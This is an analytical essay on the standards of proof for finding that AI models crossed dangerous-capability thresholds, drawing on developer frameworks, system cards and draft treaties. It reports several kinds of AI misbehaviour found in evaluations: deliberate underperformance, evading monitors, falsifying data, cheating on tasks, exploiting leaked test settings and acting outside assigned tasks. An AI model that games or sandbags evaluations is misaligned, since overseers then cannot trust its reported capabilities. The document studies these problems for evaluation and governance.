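| CAS, under the Code's compliance rules | Signatory, such as a national anti-doping agency | Balance of probabilities | Fine, loss of hosting rights, athletes compete without their flag |
| European Commission, in competition cases | Company | Precise and consistent evidence supporting a firm conviction | Fine of up to 10 per cent of turnover |

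## How findings about AI capability thresholds are made, 2023 to 2026

The company that built an AI model usually decides whether the model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and the company also set the threshold. Treaty bodies and competition authorities, by contrast, judge someone else's conduct.

### Capability thresholds and who applies them

A capability threshold is a defined level of ability at which a rule, safeguard or prohibition takes effect. Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks. OpenAI released the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework has two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop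 a highly dangerous new one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets similar thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 concerns new weapons.

A developer can still release a model that crosses one of these thresholds. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity in September 2026 because it considered the safeguards sufficient. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on those safeguards and the company's leadership decided. Outside firms and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran some of the tests, but OpenAI made the finding. A developer benefits from a finding that lets it release a model sooner, although an alarming rating can also serve as advertising.

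Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the claims with the largest consequences are often the least reproducible. For example, a developer may report that outside experts found its model's help with weapons did not exceed its threshold, but it almost never publishes the test protocol or the reasons for the threshold. The paper proposes that claims resting on evidence too sensitive even for confidential review should not count as support for a threshold finding. That rule would also be sensible for a tribunal, but it would exclude evidence on both sides. If neither the developer nor its critics could use such evidence, the result might depend on who had the burden of proof.

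### Three findings that sound alike

Developers have used three kinds of wording for a model at or near a threshold.

| Wording | What the developer asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot rule out | The evidence does not exclude the ability | GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity, 7 August 2026 |
| Treated as crossed | The safeguards apply, whether or not the model has the ability | Claude Opus 4, weapons, May 2025 |
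| Crossed | The model has the ability | GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity, 1 September 2026 |

Only a statement that a model "crossed" a threshold resembles a doping panel's finding that an athlete committed a violation. "Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence, as when nuclear inspectors report that they could not verify compliance. "Treated as crossed" describes a decision about what to do. The wording confuses even interested readers. One commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure of the difference between a model reaching a level and Anthropic treating it as if it had.

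The difference between "cannot rule out" and "crossed" can be very large. Suppose a developer wants to be 95 per cent sure that an ability is absent before ruling it out. It must then say "cannot rule out" even when the probability that the model has the ability is only 6 per cent. If a finding of "crossed" requires 75 per cent, any probability between 5 and 75 per cent leaves the question open. Developers do not publish such percentages, so a reader cannot tell whether "cannot rule out" means a remote possibility or a probable one.

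### Safeguards without a finding

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under what it calls the ASL-3 Standard, a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft. It said it had "not yet determined" whether the model's abilities required them. Its policy at the time put the risk of uncertainty on the developer, because it required the protections if a model reached a capability threshold or if Anthropic had not determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" that threshold.

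Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 covered trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from it, and tests of its ability in virology and in evading the screening of DNA orders. Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model on the key evaluations. Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3, so it adopted the standard as a precaution.

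The new measures included more than 100 security controls and filters that blocked a narrow class of weapons-related answers. They used some extra computing power and would occasionally block a legitimate question. The decision rule for standards of proof helps explain why Anthropic could reasonably act on weak evidence. If leaving out a needed safeguard is 19 times as bad as adding a needless one, the developer should add the safeguard once the probability of danger exceeds 1/(1 + 19), or 5 per cent. Anthropic also said it might remove the protections if it later concluded Opus 4 had not passed the threshold, so a mistake could be corrected.

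OpenAI took a similar step in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex and rated it High in cybersecurity as a precaution. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the first model the company "treated as High capability" in that field.

Astra's rating in biology was precautionary too. OpenAI gave the model four written tests of its ability to solve laboratory problems. The company had set an indicative threshold for each test, usually the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

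| Test | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra passed the third threshold only because OpenAI counted refusals as successes. The company trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than ignorance. Astra answered 38 of the test's 60 questions correctly, and OpenAI credited it with another 16 that it had refused or only partly answered, for a score of 90 per cent. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent. Counting the 16 as wrong would give 63 per cent, which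 is below the threshold.

OpenAI chose the method least likely to produce a finding of safety, which is reasonable when the consequence is more safeguards. The same approach would be harder to justify in a prosecution, where it would mean counting every unanswered question against the accused.

### Do high scores mean real help?

A model that answers questions well may still be little use to a novice at a laboratory bench. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, published in February 2026, that gave 153 novices laboratory tasks in biology. Some had help from language models and the others had only the internet. The main measure was completion of the core tasks, which 5.2 per cent of the group with AI help achieved, against 6.6 per cent of the other group.

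The result does not show that AI help made people worse. The percentages correspond to about four successes among the 77 people in the AI group and five among the 76 in the other group, so one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. A rough 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with AI help cutting the success rate by four fifths or nearly tripling it.

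In an analysis added after seeing the data, the researchers estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95 per cent interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, is consistent with both a modest hindrance and a large benefit. This estimate uses more of the data, including partial progress, but post-hoc analyses deserve less trust because researchers can choose among many.

A larger trial would help. If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. But trials take months, and this one used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the models that developers were assessing when it was published. OpenAI has said that laboratory studies may change its precautionary conclusion about Astra.

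### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

OpenAI went from doubt to assertion about Astra's cyber ability in less than four weeks. A model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

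| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" Critical ability |
| 18 August | Preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold |
| 1 September | "We now believe Astra meets" it |
| 3 September | Astra "reaches" Critical, and OpenAI begins its release |

The first statement was based on preliminary tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and it began monitoring the model's reasoning whenever the model acted as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, still described the evidence as preliminary. OpenAI thus took the main precautions weeks before the finding of fact.

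Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The score was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the flaws were public and some were probably in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

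The best evidence came from laboratory attacks on real software. Experts supervised the work for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that their copy lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

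Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The two sets of results may be consistent. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 subordinate agents for a day or more, whereas Irregular's test environment had no access to the public internet. The testers may also have meant different things by "hardened". Two successful attacks are strong evidence that Astra can break into hardened systems, but weaker evidence that it can break into "many" of them, a word OpenAI does not define. A higher standard of proof would not resolve this, because part of the doubt is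 about what the threshold means.

OpenAI's finding seems reasonable for a decision about safeguards. Astra's abilities were dangerous whether or not two systems count as "many", and waiting for more successful attacks would have delayed protections that were already justified. A regulator using the same definition to prohibit a model would face much harder questions about how many systems the model had to defeat and which protections each needed.

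### Clearing a model by comparison

A developer also has to decide when a model has not crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) released Claude Opus 5.5 in September under ASL-3 protections and treated it as having CB-1 capabilities. It found that the model did not reach its higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomy (the ability to do the work of large teams of top researchers or to speed that work up dramatically). It still gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards than earlier models in the same line, limiting access to biology research that could be used for good or harm.

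Anthropic thus added precautions even though it found that the model was below the higher threshold. Uncertainty seems to have been the reason. In its earlier assessment of Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but considered the judgement much less clear than before. A company that is fairly sure of a finding can still take precautions in case it is wrong, but a rule that permits only a prohibition or no restriction at all would not allow this.

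Anthropic cleared two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, mainly by comparing them with larger ones. Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 on Anthropic's general capability index, against 169.12 for Opus 5.5, and did worse on most tests. Since Opus 5.5 was below the higher thresholds, Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 was too. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, also compares that model's overall ability with that of the more capable Fable 5.

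This saves a lot of testing, but it relies on dangerous abilities rising and falling with general ability, which they do not always do. Haiku 5.5 is much weaker overall than Mythos 5.1, yet it did better on one part of a test that involved predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic found that it struggled to use the predictions to design new sequences, so the result did not change the conclusion, but it shows that ranking models by general ability is not enough. An error about Opus 5.5 would also affect every model that Anthropic cleared by comparison with it.

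In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3 but thought the process behind such decisions was breaking down. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on overall risk. The summary also reports that the model had reached the top of many of the concrete tests, which left more to judgement. Weighing overall risk suits a company choosing among safeguards, but a finding that a model crossed a prohibited threshold requires a yes or no answer.

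### Ten attempts on a cyber range

Testers often have to base a finding on only a few attempts, because each one can take days and be expensive. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 6 successes in one series of 10 attempts on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into.

Suppose a rule prohibits models that succeed more than half the time, and a model succeeds in six of ten attempts. The observed rate is 60 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 26 to 88 per cent. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50 per cent would succeed at least six times in ten attempts 38 per cent of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model's true success rate is above the threshold.

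The probability that the model is on or below the line is a different figure from that 38 per cent, and a tribunal needs a starting assumption to calculate it. If the tribunal starts by assuming that every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely, six successes in ten give a 73 per cent probability that the true rate is above one half. That would satisfy the balance of probabilities but fall just short of a 75 per cent standard.

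More attempts would help considerably. A model with a true success rate of 50 per cent would succeed at least 60 times in 100 only about 3 per cent of the time. On the same starting assumption, 60 successes in 100 would raise the probability that the model was above the line to nearly 98 per cent. But the attempts would have to be reasonably independent, because a hundred runs on one simulated network may show only that the network has a weakness this model can find.

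How testers count successes can matter even more than the number of attempts. On another of Irregular's tests, Astra solved nine of ten attack scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59 per cent. An attacker who can keep trying may care about the higher figure, while a company that wants a reliable assistant may care about the lower one. Whoever sets a threshold has to specify which measure it uses.

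METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, met an extreme version of this problem in June 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as failures gives the lower figures.

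The higher figure is about 24 times the lower. If a rule prohibited models with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the limit under one scoring method and far above it under the other. Neither method is simply wrong, because cheating does not show that the model can do the task as set, but finding a way around the test may take considerable skill, and some kinds of cheating are what a security regulator worries about. Repeating the test many times would reduce the sampling error but would not settle how to score cheating.

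### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

A working attack on a real browser is good evidence that a model can attack browsers. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have stopped too early, given it the wrong tools or phrased the task badly. If OpenAI's experts had stopped after 24 hours, they would have recorded Astra's attempt on the browser as a failure.

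Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training, longer runs or different software around the model might reveal more. This uncertainty continues after release, when thousands of users may try methods the testers never considered.

Even with good elicitation, a model's failure on every attempt can be weak evidence that it lacks a capability. If a model fails ten times out of ten, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on its true success rate is still 26 per cent. Testers would need about 300 consecutive failures to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. A 1 per cent rate may not be reassuring either, since an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

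These calculations assume that the model performs as well as it can. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, breaks this assumption. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that hides a property during testing can leave the same record as a model that never had it. The record then has a likelihood ratio of 1, in the terms used for doping evidence, and gives no reason to revise a belief about whether the model has the property. They accept that behavioural tests can establish that a capability is present.

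OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade the company's monitors, so it has at least the skill that sandbagging requires. This does not show that Astra ever did so unprompted, and OpenAI's other tests suggested that it was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. But because the monitors can miss deliberate underperformance, they cannot give much assurance that none has occurred.

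A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one setting and 50.6 per cent at a higher one. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless considered the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about Astra, because the model often recognised tests and Apollo had only three days to work.

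The true rate of awareness could be higher, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Developers look for signs of awareness in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Astra controls that reasoning much better than earlier models did. When testers asked for reasoning in a particular form, such as all lower case, it complied in 60.9 per cent of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

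Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task. If it attacked them only because it had worked out that they were simulated, the result is weaker evidence that it would attack real ones.

The table shows how weak elicitation and sandbagging affect a finding. It assumes a 50 per cent chance before testing that the model has the prohibited ability, and a 2 per cent chance that a model without the ability passes the test by luck, memory or cheating. It also assumes that strong elicitation brings out the ability in 90 per cent of capable models that are not sandbagging, and weak elicitation in 40 per cent.

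| Test conditions | Probability of the ability after a pass | Probability of the ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation, no sandbagging | 98% | 9% |
| Strong elicitation, 30 per cent of capable models sandbag | 97% | 27% |
| Weak elicitation, no sandbagging | 95% | 38% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on their exact values. Poor test conditions hardly affect what a pass can prove, because a model without the ability still rarely passes, but they make a failure much weaker evidence that the ability is absent. If a developer had to be 75 per cent sure that an ability was absent, a failed test would be enough only under the conditions in the first row.

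When a model passes a test, investigators still need to check the result, as the recalled flaw in ExploitBench shows. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, some unfinished versions of the model inferred from the words "single_true" in a setting of the test software that each question had exactly one right answer. OpenAI found the leak by reading the models' transcripts and retired the test. Investigators can usually settle doubts about a pass by repeating the task with new material, as OpenAI did with recent software flaws. They can't settle doubts about a failure this way, because nobody can try every method that a future user might.

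Seth and Sankarapu want testers to examine the model's internal activity as well. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads this activity. In one set of experiments they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. If a probe worked that well on sandbagging and flagged nothing, a tester who had put the chance of sandbagging at 30 per cent could lower it to about 2 per cent. But a probe that detects deception staged by researchers may miss other kinds. Probes also require access to the model's internal workings, which only the developer can give and independent testers rarely have.

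### What the law asks developers to prove

The European Union's AI Act avoids part of this difficulty by using training compute, which is easier to measure. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer may then present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Act's presumption resembles the Code's presumption that an approved decision limit is valid. The Act does not define "sufficiently substantiated" by reference to a standard of proof such as the balance of probabilities.

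Computing power is only a rough proxy for ability. A small model trained for one dangerous purpose could fall below the computing threshold, so Vishwarupe and colleagues would add a test for dangerous capabilities to any test based on computing power. The Act also allows the European Commission to designate a model below the threshold.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and to assess and reduce the risks. It sets a standard for the quality of the testing but not for how sure anyone must be about the result. If the Commission fined a developer, the EU courts might apply the firm conviction standard they use in competition cases, but the Act does not specify this.

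California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must report serious safety incidents and publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The developer therefore chooses the threshold and the evidence needed to show that a model has met it. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that honestly and reasonably concluded that its model was below a threshold would not break that rule merely because the model later proved more capable.

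An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, went further, but the governor vetoed it. Seth and Sankarapu argue that SB 53 kept the language of catastrophic risk while removing the means of verification, including third-party assessment. They overstate the losses by including civil penalties, since SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but their main point is sound. They rate SB 53 as depending on access that independent verifiers do not have, and Article 55 as only partly verifiable. These ratings depend partly on judgement about what access verifiers should expect.

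New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. If a developer fails to report or makes false statements, the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. To win such a case, the state would have to prove what the developer did, knew or published, which is usually much easier than proving what its model can do.

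## Which standard should govern a finding that an AI model crossed a prohibited threshold

A state that sues a developer under New York's RAISE Act can rely mostly on documents and dates. If a law prohibited models above a certain level of ability, the state would have to prove what the model itself can do, and a tribunal would need to know how sure it must be to find a violation.

### Proposals that leave the standard open

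Drafts of AI treaties describe inspections in detail but hardly mention proof. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a full draft treaty with commentary. The parties would promise not to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU AI Act presumes high-impact capabilities. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would deal with disputes. The draft does not specify how convinced the Council must be before it "determines" that a party violated the agreement. After such a finding, the Council can demand more monitoring, require the party to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which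 range from cyber sabotage to military attack.

A party may also take Protective Actions on its own initiative if there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, allows inspections of suspected sites based on "credible information". Neither draft includes "credible" in its list of definitions. In ordinary use, the word means that evidence deserves belief, but it doesn't specify how probable the accusation must be.

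Other proposals address related questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers ways to detect violations but does not address collective decision-making. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says inspectors could respond to ambiguous signs of a violation by asking for clarification, investigating, demanding more intrusive checks or a temporary pause of computing clusters, or imposing partial penalties. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggests that the parties agree in advance what counts as a significant breach.

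Some writers would put the burden of proof on developers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The developer usually prepares it and an independent third party reviews it. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would require developers to show that certain risks stay below limits set by a regulator.

None of these proposals appears to specify how sure a tribunal must be that a model crossed a prohibited threshold. The graded standards proposed below are therefore based on the doping cases and the decision rule, and do not describe existing law or anyone's published position.

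### Who pays for a mistake?

A panel asks for more proof when a doping charge is more serious because a mistaken finding harms the accused, whereas clearing a doper mostly deprives other athletes of places and prize money.

The balance is different if the allegation is that a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. If a regulator wrongly stops the model, its developer loses revenue and its users lose a product, but wrongly clearing it may harm people who never used the model, accepted no rules and had no part in the hearing. The more serious an allegation of this kind is, the stronger the reason to act on weak evidence.

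The seriousness of an allegation therefore affects the standard of proof in two opposite ways, which doping panels rarely have to separate. The danger of the alleged ability reduces the proof needed to protect other people, while the severity of a sanction increases the proof needed to impose it. A tribunal that only bore in mind "the seriousness of the allegation", as Article 3.1 of the Code requires, would not know whether to require more proof or less.

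Justice Dixon's other reason for caution, that grave wrongdoing is inherently unlikely, is also weaker here because most new flagship models are more capable than the ones before them. OpenAI found a model Critical in cybersecurity about seven months after it treated one as High. The prior odds of a crossing may be tiny for a small model, but they could easily be 50-50 for the largest model yet trained.

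Stopping a model can also harm third parties. A model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them, and a delay may leave hospitals or banks exposed for longer. The right standard therefore depends on how the harms of each error compare. If a missed crossing is nine times as harmful as a wrongful halt, halting the model is justified once the probability of a crossing reaches 0.10. The bar for penalising the developer is 0.75 if a wrongful penalty is three times as harmful as a missed one. Both ratios are assumptions, but under them the same evidence can justify a halt and fall well short of justifying a penalty.

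### Would one of the familiar standards do?

Courts everywhere can apply the balance of probabilities, which treats wrongly finding a violation and wrongly missing one as equally serious. CAS used it against the Russian anti-doping agency, which had to answer for evidence it did not control. It also suits a finding about a product, which need not imply that anyone behaved badly. But a single standard of 50 per cent would be too high for halting a release and too low for imposing a penalty. A regulator that saw a 40 per cent chance that a model could design a pathogen would have to let the developer release the model, while at 51 per cent it could impose a ruinous fine.

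There is a good case for using comfortable satisfaction to decide penalties. CAS developed it for bodies that lack police powers, enforce rules their members have accepted and can end a career. An international AI agency would be in much the same position. The requirement in *Cesare* for confidence in the quality of the evidence would also be useful when a charge rests on one benchmark. As a general standard, however, comfortable satisfaction would protect developers at the expense of the people their models could harm. If it means a probability of about 75 per cent, a model that was 70 per cent likely to have crossed the threshold would stay in use while investigators looked for more evidence.

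A government accused of breaking a treaty would probably ask for proof beyond reasonable doubt, and could cite the "fully conclusive" evidence that the International Court of Justice required of Bosnia. A finding could, after all, destroy an investment of billions. But requiring a probability of 90 per cent before halting a model implies that a wrongful halt is nine times as bad as a missed crossing, the reverse of the assumption above. That standard would also be hard for testers to meet. Under a rule against models that succeed more than half the time, and with the same starting assumption as in the cyber range example, a model would have to succeed in at least eight of ten attempts before the probability of a crossing passed 90 per cent.

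The criminal standard makes more sense for military force. The draft superintelligence agreement treats Protective Actions as a last resort, requires them to be necessary and proportionate, and has the Executive Council review them. But "credible evidence" could include a suspicion only 10 per cent likely to be right. If states attacked whenever the probability was 10 per cent, nine out of ten attacks would hit a project that was not building superintelligence.

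The draft gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors once the Council has called for a challenge inspection. An inspection is less destructive than an attack and usually more informative, so a low standard of proof is appropriate for demanding one. Refusal to allow the inspection could then count as evidence. A supporter of the draft could answer that nine mistaken attacks are acceptable because one missed superintelligence would kill everyone, but that comparison leaves out the wars that mistaken attacks might start and assumes that the only alternative is to do nothing.

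### Making the developer prove that the model is below the line

Alternatively, a regulator could stop a model on modest evidence and require the developer to prove that the model had not crossed the threshold. The developer has the model, the training records and the staff who understand them, so it can investigate most easily. It also created the uncertainty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) favours this approach partly because it would give developers a reason to invest in better safety techniques. Anthropic accepted a voluntary version when it promised stronger protections for any model that it could not show to be sufficiently far below a threshold.

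Developers would have to prove that a model lacks a capability, which is difficult. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, give "the model cannot perform X harmful capability" as an example of a claim in a safety case. An aircraft manufacturer can support such a claim with a design specification. Lee and colleagues point out that AI developers have no comparable document because they discover what a model can do only after training it. Seth and Sankarapu doubt that behavioural tests can exclude hidden properties, but accept that such tests are often adequate for narrow limits on ability when the consequences are moderate. A prohibited threshold, however, would presumably concern severe consequences.

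How hard the developer's burden is to meet depends on how sure the tribunal must be. A commenter in *Reframing the burden of proof*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, describes a rule under which developers would have to show "beyond-a-reasonable-doubt" that their models are safe. Another prefers to speak of a burden of evidence, because a developer can report what its testers tried but cannot conclusively prove safety. Applied literally, the reasonable-doubt rule would probably ban every model near the threshold.

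A less demanding version would require the developer to bring the probability of a crossing below 10 per cent. The table extends the earlier example about elicitation and sandbagging to a model with a 20 per cent probability of having the ability before the test. It shows how likely the model is to have the ability after it fails.

| Test conditions | Starting probability 50% | Starting probability 20% |
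|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation, no sandbagging | 9% | 2% |
| Strong elicitation, 30 per cent of capable models sandbag | 27% | 9% |
| Weak elicitation, no sandbagging | 38% | 13% |

A developer whose model is probably well below the line can meet the burden with thorough tests, even if some sandbagging is possible. If the odds are even before testing that a model has crossed the line, the developer also has to rule out sandbagging, which nobody can do reliably yet. In practice, the reversed burden would keep models some distance from the line. That may be desirable, but it would prohibit more than the text of the threshold suggests.

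This rule differs from a low standard of proof for the regulator mainly when there is little evidence. Halting a model when the regulator shows a 10 per cent probability of a crossing sets the same threshold as halting it unless the developer shows a 90 per cent probability that there was none. But if nobody has tested the model, the developer can release it when the regulator bears the burden of proof, and cannot when the developer bears it. The drafters could reasonably use training compute to choose between the two rules, placing the burden on developers for the largest models and on the regulator for the rest.

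### Separate standards for a hold, a crossing and a penalty

No single standard is suitable because the regulator has more than one decision to make. Nuclear safety offers a partial precedent. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Those figures measure risk rather than proof, but they show that a regulator can attach different responses to different levels.

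For a prohibited AI capability, three decisions would cover most of what a regulator needs to do.

| Decision | Effect | What the tribunal must find | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary hold | Stops release and risky use while testing continues | A real possibility, based on evidence, that the model crossed | 0.10 |
| Confirmed crossing | Keeps the model out of use until the developer changes it or wins a review | The model probably crossed, after a full series of agreed tests | 0.50 |
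| Penalty | Fines or sanctions the developer or state | The model crossed and the respondent was at fault | 0.75 |

The bar for a hold is based on the assumption that a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a short, needless halt. A confirmed crossing harms the developer much more than a hold does, because the developer may lose the model altogether. If that loss is nine times as bad as a short halt, it is as bad as a missed crossing, and the formula gives a bar of 0.5.

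Penalties need a higher standard of proof partly because the other two decisions, placing a hold and confirming a crossing, have already dealt with the danger. Once either one keeps the model out of use, failing to punish its developer does not expose anyone to the model. That failure weakens deterrence, which matters, but less than an attack on a hospital would. The risk to third parties therefore justifies quick holds but gives little reason to make punishment easy. A penalty resembles a doping sanction much more closely than the other two decisions do, so the doping standard of comfortable satisfaction is suitable for it.

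### One model at a probability of 0.6

Suppose a treaty prohibits any model that can break into more than half of an agreed class of hardened systems without human help. In early tests, a new model succeeds in five of nine attempts. If the agency starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, the probability that the true rate is above one half is about 0.6.

The agency should impose a hold. If the estimated probability of a crossing is 0.6, a needless halt does 1 unit of harm, and a missed crossing does 9, then the expected harm is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for a hold and 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 for release. Even a large error in the estimated probability would not change the decision.

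The rule should require the full series of tests before the agency can confirm a crossing. The agency could also confirm the crossing based on the number alone, since 0.6 is above 0.5, but nine attempts are very few, and a few weeks of testing could change the answer.

The tribunal should not penalize the developer. If a wrongful penalty does 3 units of harm and a missed one does 1, a 40% chance that the penalty is wrongful gives punishing the developer an expected harm of 0.4 × 3, or 1.2, compared with 0.6 for not punishing it. The tribunal would also need evidence of fault, which test scores do not provide.

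The agency then makes 40 more attempts on new targets. The table gives three possible totals.

| Successes in 49 attempts | Probability of a crossing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 94% | Crossing confirmed; penalty if the developer was at fault |
| 22 | 24% | Crossing not confirmed, but still above the bar for a hold |
| 19 | 6% | Hold ends |

For the middle result, the agency should extend the hold if further tests could settle the matter soon. If not, it has to choose between release and a lasting prohibition. With a standard of proof of 0.5, it would release the model, which many people would find hard to accept when there is a one-in-four chance that the model has crossed the threshold.

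The agency could reduce the danger by limiting the model to vetted users and monitoring their use. The result also depends on the assumption that a lasting prohibition does as much harm as a missed crossing. If a missed crossing does three times as much harm, the bar for confirming a crossing falls to 0.25, and 22 successes would fall only just short.

### Proving ability, fault and the conditions of the test

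For a hold or a confirmed crossing, the agency should have to prove only what the model can do. The developer's beliefs are relevant evidence but not conclusive, just as Korneev's secrecy about bromantan did not show that it was a stimulant. An honest mistake should not be a defence, because a model is no less dangerous when its developer is unaware of what it can do.

A penalty should depend on the developer's conduct. Raman and colleagues warn against discouraging developers from making good-faith efforts to detect small increases in ability. Penalising every crossing would discourage those efforts, because a developer could most easily avoid a penalty by not testing for such increases. The law could instead penalise a developer that hid a result, broke a hold, skipped a required test, or released a model when it knew or ought to have known that the model had crossed the threshold. The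 words "ought to have known" are needed to cover a developer that deliberately avoids finding out.

The tribunal should apply the standard to the charge as a whole. A charge of knowingly releasing a prohibited model requires both that the model crossed the threshold and that the developer knew it had. If the tribunal is 94 per cent sure that the model crossed the threshold, and 78 per cent sure that the developer knew if it did, each part passes a 75 per cent test. But the probability that both are true is only 73 per cent, so the charge should narrowly fail. A charge of hiding test results might still succeed, because it does not depend on whether the model crossed the threshold.

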